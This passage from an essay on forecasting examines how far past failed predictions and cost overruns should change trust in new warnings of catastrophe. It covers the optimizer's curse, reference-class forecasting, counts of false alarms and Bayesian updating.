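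Suppose an analyst estimates the value of ten plans that are all worth exactly 0, then recommends the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate has a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −1 and 1. About 93.3% of such estimates fall below 1.5, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The highest estimate is therefore above 1.5 about half the time, and its average is 1.54. Since the recommended plan is worth 0, it should be expected to fall short of its estimate by about one and a half standard deviations. With three plans the expected shortfall is 0.85, and with thirty it is about 2.

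The analyst's ten estimates were each unbiased, but choosing the highest introduced a bias, because a plan is more likely to rank first if its estimate is much too high.

Expected disappointment shrinks when the plans differ in true value, because the plan chosen is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values of three plans lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 they first published. When the values lie three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07.

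The problem is worse when some estimates are less accurate than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. One box was marked 50, and its estimate could be off by only a coin or so. The other nine estimates could be off by up to 19, and the highest of them was 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so the box marked 50 was the better choice. Estimates for decades-long plans probably have larger errors than estimates for short ones, so a long-term plan that looks better than every alternative deserves extra suspicion.

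Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst believed about such plans beforehand. In a simple case, where both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve, the corrected value is

average + s² / (s² + e²) × (estimate − average),

where s is the standard deviation of the plans' true values and e is that of the errors. If the average plan is worth 0 and s and e are both 1, an estimate of 1.5 becomes 0.75. If e is 3, it becomes 0.15. In the example of the ten plans, s is 0 and every estimate becomes 0, which is right. When all the errors are the same size the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the analyst picks the same plan but expects less of it.

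Several readers of the introduction objected that this treats s as known, when estimating it is the hard part. This is a serious difficulty for an unfamiliar technology. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between options tested in experiments, adds that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants, such as an accurate estimate of the winner's value or the least regret about the choice.

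The curse probably accounts for some of the overruns in Flyvbjerg's data. He and Bester concede that if governments build only projects with favorable forecasts, those projects will show underestimated costs and overestimated benefits even if every estimate was honest. They cannot measure the effect because unbuilt projects have no final costs to compare with their estimates. The curse cannot explain why the students finished their theses late, since they were not choosing among projects by how soon they would finish.

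### Reference-class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to make people use comparable cases. A forecaster first chooses a reference class and finds out how outcomes in it were distributed. The forecaster then makes an intuitive estimate for the new case and judges how well such intuitions predict results in that field. Finally, the forecaster moves the estimate towards the class average, going further if intuition predicts badly.

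In their example, a publisher's editor is more impressed by a new novel than by 95% of similar books and so expects it to sell better than 95% of them. To use invented figures, if similar novels sell 10,000 copies on average, the editor intuitively expects 50,000, and past impressions have had a correlation of 0.3 with sales, the corrected forecast is 10,000 + 0.3 × 40,000, or 22,000. Smith and Winkler's correction uses nearly the same arithmetic, and both give a striking estimate less weight when the method behind it is unreliable.

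Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for public works, now called reference-class forecasting. Suppose planners estimate that a railway will cost £1 billion, and ten comparable lines overran by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 35, 45, 60, 80 and 115%. A government willing to accept a two-in-ten chance of exceeding its budget uses the eighth figure, 60%, and sets aside £1.6 billion. One that accepts an even chance sets aside about £1.3 billion. The planners don't have to work out what will go wrong on the new line. Britain and Denmark have made the method compulsory for some public projects, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Switzerland as other places that have used it.

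When Kahneman and Tversky proposed their version of reference-class forecasting, they said that nobody had systematically evaluated it. Flyvbjerg and Bester now cite eight works as independent confirmation of the method's value and accuracy. One of these compared forecasting methods on real projects and found that reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. This is encouraging, but the summary comes from the method's developer, and at least one of the eight works instead tested whether training improves forecasts of political events.

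The student experiments suggest that using past cases can remove the bias but leave each individual forecast about as far off as before. A transport ministry with hundreds of projects would still benefit greatly, because the remaining errors mostly cancel out across projects. The method helps much less with a plan that people will try only once.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data because the outcomes lie in the distant future. They gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique question. As a partial solution, they suggested comparing the percentages by which programmes exceed their budgets. These are easier to compare than the costs of, for example, a new reactor and a new aircraft, because they depend on how realistically people plan. But someone still has to decide which programmes are similar enough,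 and people disagree about that.

### Hirschman's objection

In a 1967 essay, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating difficulties can be useful. He thought people also underestimate their own creativity, so they would never start many worthwhile projects if they saw the obstacles clearly. Once they start, they find solutions they could not have planned. He called this the principle of the Hiding Hand. One of his examples was a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which lost its bamboo supply when the surrounding forests flowered and died. The operators found bamboo elsewhere and began experimenting with other plants.

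If Hirschman was right, past cost overruns would be a poor reason to distrust plans, because benefits would exceed their forecasts too. Some projects fit this description. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% above the estimate. A light railway near Karlsruhe, Germany, cost 78% more than planned, and its benefits were 158% above the estimate.

Flyvbjerg tested the principle statistically in 2016 and rejected it, and he and Bester got the same result with a larger sample. In 80% of projects, the extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost. They also checked whether the gains from the successful fifth outweighed the losses from the rest, as a few successful start-ups can pay for many failures, and found that the losses were larger.

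Other researchers, among them the project-management scholar Lavagnon Ika, replied that Flyvbjerg had tested a cruder claim than Hirschman's. Hirschman wrote about how people solve problems once committed to a project, and much of what they gain, such as new skills or a new industry, does not show up in first-year passenger counts. Flyvbjerg and Bester answer that wider benefits should be roughly proportional to use, and that projects which start below forecast usually stay there. Five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and numbers were still below forecast after twenty years. This is a good answer for a tunnel, but it is less convincing for a factory whose staff learn a trade that they later practise elsewhere.

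The statistical test may also be too strict, because it seems to compare percentages. Suppose a project is forecast to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but it costs 140 and brings 240. The net benefit is still 100, yet the project would fail such a test because costs rose by 40% and benefits by only 20%. Comparing absolute amounts would probably show that benefits made up for the overrun in more than one project in five. The general principle still would not hold, because benefits fell short of forecasts on average and so could not offset the higher costs.

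Hirschman's principle may hold best where people can easily change course. For example, the mill could switch to other bamboo, but a tunnel with too few passengers has no other use.

### Plans to control a dangerous technology

Nobody has a database of attempts to manage a technology's dangers over decades. In the few well-known cases, the goal is often vague and nobody knows what would have happened without the attempt.

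Some people saw a problem early but understood it too poorly to plan for it. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm as carbon dioxide increased, and his result was of the right order of magnitude. But he expected carbon dioxide levels to take thousands of years to double and thought the warming would be welcome, so a policy based on his views would have encouraged people to burn more coal.

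The mathematician Norbert Wiener began to warn about automation in 1947, and in 1949 he offered to help the leader of the American car workers' union prepare for mass unemployment. Mass unemployment did not come in the following decades, and Wiener no longer mentioned it in a 1960 essay on automation. He had not studied the economics closely, so his mistake is weak evidence about whether a more careful person could have planned better.

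The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep nuclear research secret. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned a patent on it to the British navy to keep it unpublished. In early 1939, after chemists in Berlin split uranium, he asked physicists in America and France to stop publishing the measurements that would show whether a bomb was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published a paper in April. Within days, German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

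Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a result showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German researchers tested impure graphite, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. The secrecy also unintentionally alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one too.

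Biologists seem to have done better in the 1970s. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the next February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. Either the precautions worked or the experiments had never been very dangerous, and most biologists now lean towards the second view. Asilomar was also hardly a long-term plan, since the participants already had the technique in their laboratories and could change the rules as they learned more.

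The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a better example of a plan that lasted. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine countries have it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea joined and left, and the recognised powers have not disarmed. The bomb's limited spread is partly due to American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme, and Kennedy's figure may have been too high. But the treaty's inspections and five-yearly reviews allowed members to respond to cases its drafters had not foreseen, so it did not depend on knowing in 1968 which governments would be tempted.

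## How often have warnings of catastrophe been false alarms?

Kennedy's warning of fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers did not come true, and neither did many others. Sceptics of new warnings can list famines that never came, metals that never ran out and computers that were expected to fail when 2000 began. Such a list shows that warnings can be wrong, but not how often, because it leaves out the ones that came true. In three attempts at a proper count, 5%, 42% and 100% of the warnings examined were false.

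### What Ehrlich predicted

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the fight to feed everyone was already lost. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any new emergency programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions extended the period to the 1980s.

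Famines did strike Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia in those two decades, but they killed a few million people, perhaps one or two percent of the number he had predicted. The world's annual death rate fell from about 13 per thousand people in the late 1960s to below 10 by 1990.

In 1990 Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote that at least 200 million people, mostly children, had died of hunger and hunger-related disease since 1968. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show that the forecast was correct, because malnutrition was already killing huge numbers of children before 1968 and Paul Ehrlich had predicted that the death rate would rise. He also can't easily claim that the new wheat and rice varieties of those years averted the disaster, because he had said that no programme could.

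### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become more expensive, and let him choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen by September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

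The basket lost about 36% of its real value, not the 58% that people sometimes infer from Ehrlich's payment. American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so a basket that kept its real value would have gone from $1,000 to about $1,580. Ehrlich paid roughly 36% of that amount.

The result of the bet depended heavily on the decade. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) scores each metal separately for each decade since 1900 and finds that the two men would have split the wins about evenly. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of those 99 periods, and 59.5% of the 84 periods of 25 years. But the periods overlap, so a ten-year period starting in 1950 shares nine years with one starting in 1951. The data contain only about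 ten separate decades, and chance alone could produce six wins in ten.

HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, a reply to an earlier version of that paper, makes two changes that favour Simon. It measures prices by how long an American blue-collar worker had to work to afford the metals, and Simon then wins 54.2% of the periods. It also removes the years in which the United States was at war, and he wins 69.9% of the remaining 73. Working time is a reasonable measure of how well people live, but it can fall because wages rise, even if a metal is getting scarcer. The war adjustment is harder to defend. The original contract would have cancelled the bet only if the country was at war on one day in September 1990. Leaving out 37 years removes the years of the War on Terror, and with them much of the price boom after 2000, when Kiel and colleagues found that Ehrlich would have done best.

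The longer price record is better evidence, and it mostly supports Simon. Our World in Data reports that the five metals cost about as much in recent years as in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. Ehrlich had expected prices to rise steeply. But metal prices don't test his main warning, which was about food.

Ehrlich might have won a different bet. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on a list of mainly environmental trends, including rising temperatures. Simon refused, saying he would bet on human welfare but not on conditions that might affect it. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak conclude in *Care to Wager Again?* that the first decade favoured Ehrlich and Schneider on the trends that can be measured satisfactorily.

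### *The Limits to Growth*

Lists of failed warnings often include both Ehrlich's book and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. They built a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and ran it to the year 2100 under different assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world economy worked, industrial output and food per person peaked early in the twenty-first century, then fell steeply, and population fell later. In other runs, people limited births and industrial growth early enough to avoid a collapse. The four said that none of these runs was an exact prediction.

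Critics often say *The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted that oil would run out by 1992. The date comes from a table of how long reserves would last under different assumptions. Known oil reserves would last 31 years at constant use, or 20 years if use kept growing at the rate of the time. If use kept growing but reserves turned out to be five times larger, they would last 50 years. The critics treated the 20-year figure as a forecast. But the 50-year figure would have failed as a forecast too, because oil had not run out by 2022. Use had grown more slowly than the table assumed, and companies had found more oil.

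Two researchers later checked the scenarios against data. Graham Turner (2008) found that data from 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run much better than the run in which people limited growth. Gaya Herrington (2021) used a newer version of the model and data up to about 2020, and found that two scenarios fitted best. One assumes twice the original resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline.

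These checks are weaker support than they seem. In the scenarios that fitted well, most of the curves rise together until about now and separate later. Someone who expected another century of growth would have predicted nearly the same data up to 2000. The warning of collapse is therefore still mostly untested, although the standard run projected a peak at about this time and world industrial output has not clearly begun to fall.

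### Hansen and Tickner's count

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 warnings that somebody had called false alarms.

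They counted a case as truly false only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | mobile phones and brain cancer |
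| Alarm raised, but no regulation followed | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat, which also prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a 1977 American rule requiring a cancer warning on saccharin, American regulators' long refusal to approve more irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in full force.

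In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a swine flu virus resembling the one behind the pandemic of 1918, and one of them died. New flu strains had often caused a few cases late in one winter and many more the next. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The epidemic never came, and in December officials suspended the programme because of a possible link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by then.

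Hansen and Tickner doubt that Ford's decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew then, and the costs support their view. The programme cost roughly $225 million, including later lawsuits, while the 1957 flu pandemic had cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a repeat of 1957, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a repeat was above about 3%, leaving aside the people the vaccine harmed. At 3%, about 32 of every 33 such alarms would be false, and acting on all of them would still roughly break even. So a high rate of false alarms does not show that people were wrong to give the warnings or to act on them.

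### Objections to the count

Hansen and Tickner collected only warnings that somebody had already called false, so they left out dangers that nobody disputes. Their figure of 4 in 88 shows that critics often dismiss warnings as false alarms too soon, but it doesn't measure the share of all warnings that are false.

The definition also suits a study of regulation better than a study of warnings. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so the alarm was false, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. But not every alarm in that category was false, since it includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women before its maker withdrew it.

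The share of false alarms depends heavily on how one counts these cases. If only the 28 real risks and the 4 false alarms count, 12.5% were false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false too, the share is 15 out of 43, or 35%. If all 32 uncertain cases are also false, it is 47 out of 75, or 63%. Some of the uncertain cases have come to look more like false alarms since 2013. For example, Karipidis and colleagues (2024), in a review for the World Health Organization, concluded that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

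Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the count, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. He argued that they had called highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value, or a statistical association as a proven cause. By such standards even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

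A risk can also be real but much smaller than people feared. Acid rain counts as real because an American government programme found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir forests, although it found that most forests were not known to be damaged. This is fair if the question is whether acid rain does harm, but a warning of catastrophe is a claim about how much harm there will be, and may be wrong even if the harm is real.

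Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they are confident that real false alarms are rare. They also argue openly for more precaution.

### Two other counts

Researchers with the opposite sympathies concluded that the warnings they studied were false alarms. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), an unpublished manuscript from a project with the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, compares concern about climate change with earlier alarms to predict how it will turn out. Green and Armstrong gathered 71 proposed cases and kept 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of human catastrophe and called for strong action. Green reports that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Governments acted in 23 of the cases, and he judged that their actions did harm in 20.

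The statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two of Green and Armstrong's cases that he knew about in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize* (2013). Green and Armstrong had scored the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, at −1, meaning that the effect was the opposite of the forecast. Gelman had studied radon for years, and most experts think it causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States. The warning about electrical wiring also got a −1, although the consensus was that wiring has no effect on cancer. Gelman also doubted that either case belonged in a comparison with global warming, because both risks, unlike the feared effects of warming, have an obvious upper limit.

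Hansen and Tickner list radon and mercury in fish among the real risks, but Armstrong's co-author called mercury in fish a "bad alarm" in the American newspaper The Gazette. So the two teams disagree about individual cases as well as about which cases to include.

The sociologist Allan Mazur chose cases in a better way. According to Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971, using a list that Edward Lawless had published in 1977. Lawless made the list before scientists had settled many of the cases, so he could not choose them by how they turned out. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so 42% were false alarms.

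Even this estimate is rough, because with only 31 cases the uncertainty ranges from about a quarter to three-fifths. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as the source for two alleged false alarms, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, and judge both risks real. If those two are among Mazur's 13, counting them as real risks would lower his share of false alarms to 35%. His list also contains only controversies, so it probably omits dangers that everyone accepted at once.

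Mazur found that warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also true more often when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These patterns are more useful for judging a new warning than the overall share of false alarms, but they have exceptions. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in 1962, was writing as a journalist and not from a laboratory.

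None of the three counts includes many warnings of society-wide disaster. The warnings Mazur counted are mostly about health, and a false alarm about a sweetener is poor evidence about warnings of famine or nuclear war.

### Warnings that people heeded

When people heed a warning and nothing bad happens, as after Asilomar, we need other evidence to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was never real.

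There is evidence that the warning about the ozone layer was correct. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and break down ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased the gases out almost completely. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In a simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009), a world without these controls lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

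Nobody can observe what would have happened to the ozone layer without controls, but scientists had measured both the chemistry and the damage before the controls took effect. A book published in 1994 still treated the destruction of the ozone layer as an exaggerated fear, so it was included among the 88 alleged false alarms. As the ozone layer recovers, people who look only at the outcome will increasingly make the same mistake.

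The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could confuse 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and there were few serious failures on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that much of the money was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little had few problems either. But the comparison is imperfect, because they generally depended less on old, specially written software and benefited when suppliers in other countries fixed shared products.

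Some faults did get through. American officials lost data from spy satellites for several days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The bug was therefore real, and some of the repairs surely prevented harm. But the experience of countries that prepared little suggests that the forecasts of general collapse were greatly exaggerated.

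### Warnings of extinction

Nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. Sceptics are right that every such prediction so far has been wrong, but people could have said the same at any time in history, however great the danger was. Smaller catastrophes, such as the Black Death and the Second World War, left survivors who could record who had foreseen them.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies a similar idea to natural disasters. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes partly by counting past events. But if a disaster had prevented humans from evolving, we would not be here to count it. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the record makes such disasters look rarer than they are, and they call the missing part of the record an anthropic shadow.

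Suppose 10,000 planets like the Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption. Intelligent life later develops on only a tenth of the planets that have one and, for simplicity, on all the others. Then 5,000 inhabited planets have had no eruption, and 500 have had one. Only 500 of the 5,500 inhabited planets, or 9%, show signs of an eruption, although the true chance was 50%.

Critics, including Jessica Taylor in a 2023 essay, reply that survival is itself evidence of low risk. People who find no eruption in their planet's past can compare the 50% hypothesis with one on which the chance is only 5%. The critics count the planets that would produce people who find no eruption, which is 5,000 out of 10,000 on the first hypothesis and 9,500 on the second. The clean record therefore favours the lower risk by 1.9 to 1, the same ratio they would get by ignoring the shadow.

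Defenders of the anthropic shadow argument compare only inhabited planets. If the risk is high, 91% of these planets have a clean record, and if it is low, 99.5% do, so a clean record favours the lower risk by only 1.09 to 1. Defenders and critics disagree about whether people should count their own existence as evidence or take it for granted, and philosophers have not settled the question.

The critics have a stronger case for dangers that arose when people were already around to watch. Someone worried about nuclear war in 1945 might not have survived the following decades, so the fact that civilisation did is ordinary evidence that the yearly risk was not very high. It is only weak evidence that the risk was very low, because even with a 1% risk every year, the chance of getting through eighty years is about 45%.

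The survivorship argument explains why no prediction of human extinction has come true, since nobody would be left to record one that did. But it doesn't fully excuse the failed predictions. Someone who gave a 90% chance of extinction within ten years still made a bad forecast if humanity survived the decade.

### Alexander's two essays

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote two essays in 2024 about people who dismiss a warning by citing earlier false alarms. He had warnings about AI in mind, but his points apply to any warning.

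In "Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument", Scott Alexander looks for a sensible version of the argument that because people once wrongly feared coffee, a new fear must also be wrong. The coffee story could show that a warning can be mistaken, but hardly anyone denies that. It could illustrate a general rule that most scares come to nothing, but that rule would require evidence that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander thinks nobody has provided this evidence and that doing so may be impossible. The story could also be one piece of evidence among many, as good tanks are one reason to expect an army to win. But an example found by searching for false alarms is almost no evidence, because everybody already knew there was at least one to find.

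Alexander admitted that he had liked a similar argument on his own side. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but it is a single chosen case, so it is no better as evidence than the coffee example. Kings had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander argued that they did help bring about revolutions in England and France, so the coffee example is not even a clear false alarm.

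His request for a count is reasonable, but Mazur's study partly provides one. If about 40% of public warnings are false, "most scares come to nothing" is a poor rule, at least for the health scares Mazur studied.

A better objection is that a single failure can be informative when the new warning relies on the same reasoning. Ehrlich assumed that supply could not keep up with growing demand, and he was wrong because farmers raised their yields. His error is a good reason to question any new warning that makes the same assumption, even if it is the only example anyone gives. Coffee is a bad example because it usually has nothing in common with the new case except that people were worried.

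In the other essay, Alexander imagined a man who takes larger and larger doses of an untested drug. A friend warns him that 100 milligrams might not be safe. He takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. He decides that the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander concluded that if something will happen eventually, a warning that it may happen now is not a failed prediction just because it doesn't happen then.

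This is right if the friend gave each dose a small chance of killing him. If the friend said 50% each time, the chance of surviving three doses was 1 in 8 by that estimate, so his survival is some reason to doubt the friend's judgement. If the friend never gave a probability or named a dose that would prove the warning wrong, no result could count against it. So the drug story is a defence only for people who were modest about timing, and a listener can check that only if they gave numbers.

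### What eighty safe steps show

Even when people state their probabilities honestly, a run of safe steps can make the next one look more or less dangerous. Suppose two people each think the first step of some process has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

One of them believes that the danger is certain to start at one of 100 steps, each equally likely. This is like the drug, where some dose is certain to kill. After 80 safe steps, the danger must start at one of the last 20, so the risk of the next step is 5%.

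The other believes that every step carries the same risk, as when someone repeats an experiment, but doesn't know how large that risk is. A Beta(1,99) distribution can describe this uncertainty. It gives an average risk of 1 in 100 and behaves roughly as if the person had already seen 99 safe steps and one disaster. Each safe step adds one to the total, so after 80 of them the estimated risk is 1 in 180, or about 0.6%.

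After *n* safe steps, the first person's estimate is 1/(100 − *n*) and the second's is 1/(100 + *n*). Both started at 1/100 and saw the same events, but after 80 safe steps the first estimate is nine times the second. Neither person has made a mistake; they disagree about what kind of danger they face, and the safe steps alone cannot fully settle that.

The safe steps give some information about who is right. The first person would have given 80 safe steps in a row a probability of 20%, and the second 99/179, or 55%. Someone who began by giving the two views equal weight should now give the first about 27%, which puts the chance of disaster on the next step at 0.27 × 5% + 0.73 × 0.6%, or about 1.7%. After a long safe record, this person favours the more reassuring view but also expects more danger from the next step than at the start.

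The first person's estimate rises so much only because that person assumes the 100 steps certainly include a dangerous point. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that no such point exists puts the risk of the first step at 0.1%, and the risk of the next step after 80 safe ones at only about 0.11%. With a drug, toxicology gives good reason to believe that some dose is fatal. Without a comparable reason in another case, a run of safe steps should hardly raise the estimated risk of the next one.

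## How much should past failures change a probability?

The person who gave equal weight to the two views of the eighty safe steps, and ended up giving one of them 27%, was using Bayes' rule. This rule sets how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4. The rule is then

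new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, with 80% of her predictions coming true, or poor, with 30% coming true. Then one of her predictions fails. A good forecaster fails 20% of the time and a poor one 70%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 by this ratio lowers the probability that she is good from 50% to 22%. A second, independent failure would lower it to 7.5%. If her first prediction had come true instead, the probability would have risen to 73%.

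The listener's trust in her next prediction falls less sharply, because even a poor forecaster is sometimes right. The first failure lowers the chance that it will come true from 55%, the average of 80% and 30%, to 41%.

A failed forecast is evidence for one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the failure is more likely under the first. Almost everyone who forecast in 2010 how many people would fly in 2020 was badly wrong because of the pandemic. A good forecaster would have missed by nearly as much as a poor one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the failure is very weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that nothing can interrupt the steady growth of air traffic. Similarly, the cost overruns in Flyvbjerg's data are strong evidence that estimates for large projects are too low, but weak evidence about which planners were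 honest.

### Noise and bias

The right correction for an unreliable kind of judgement depends on whether its errors are bias or noise.

Bias shifts an estimate in a known direction. Railways have cost 40% more than planned on average, so someone who hears that a new line will cost £1 billion should expect it to cost about £1.4 billion. Noise gives no reason to move every estimate up or every estimate down. But it makes extreme estimates suspect, because an estimate is often extreme partly by accident, so the right response is to pull it towards the base rate. Smith and Winkler's correction does this for the value of a plan. A simple version for probabilities is

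P = r·p + (1 − r)·b,

where p is the probability that an argument claims, r is the chance that arguments of this kind track the truth, and b is the base rate. There are two cases. Either the argument tracks the truth, and the listener should believe p, or it is worthless, and the listener should believe whatever was reasonable without it, which is b. The formula weights the two cases by their probabilities.

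Suppose someone argues that a technology has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, and half of all such arguments are reliable. If the argument is unreliable, we use the rate of disaster among comparable technologies instead. If one in a hundred of those has caused a disaster, the overall probability of disaster is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.455. If half of them have, it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.70.

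| Chance that the argument tracks the truth (r) | Result if b = 0.01 | Result if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.188 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The less a listener trusts the argument, the more the answer depends on b. However, a record of failed arguments is evidence only about r. It can show that such arguments are seldom reliable, but not how often comparable technologies cause disasters, which depends largely on technologies that nobody warned about. People who agree completely about the record can therefore still reach very different probabilities, and in practice their choice of b depends heavily on how they frame the question.

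A low r also weakens a warning less than people often suppose. If only one argument in ten tracks the truth and b is 0.01, the result is still about 10%. For the result to fall to 2%, only about one such argument in ninety could track the truth. Even if all 26 of the alarms Green studied were false, as he claims, that wouldn't establish so low a rate, because 26 false alarms in a row would happen about 5% of the time if one alarm in nine were right.

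Distrusting an argument can also raise an estimate. If a reassuring argument puts a risk at 1%, half of such arguments are reliable, and the base rate is 10%, the listener should estimate the risk at 5.5%, the average of 1% and 10%.

Estimating r requires the base rate for the old predictions as well as their hit rate. Kahn and Wiener seem to have given each of their hundred innovations a probability of at least 83%, and about 45 came true. If 10% of comparable innovations would have arrived anyway, the formula gives 0.45 = 0.83r + 0.1(1 − r), so r is about 0.48. If 30% would have arrived anyway, r is about 0.28. Nobody measured the base rate in 1967, so the record alone doesn't determine r.

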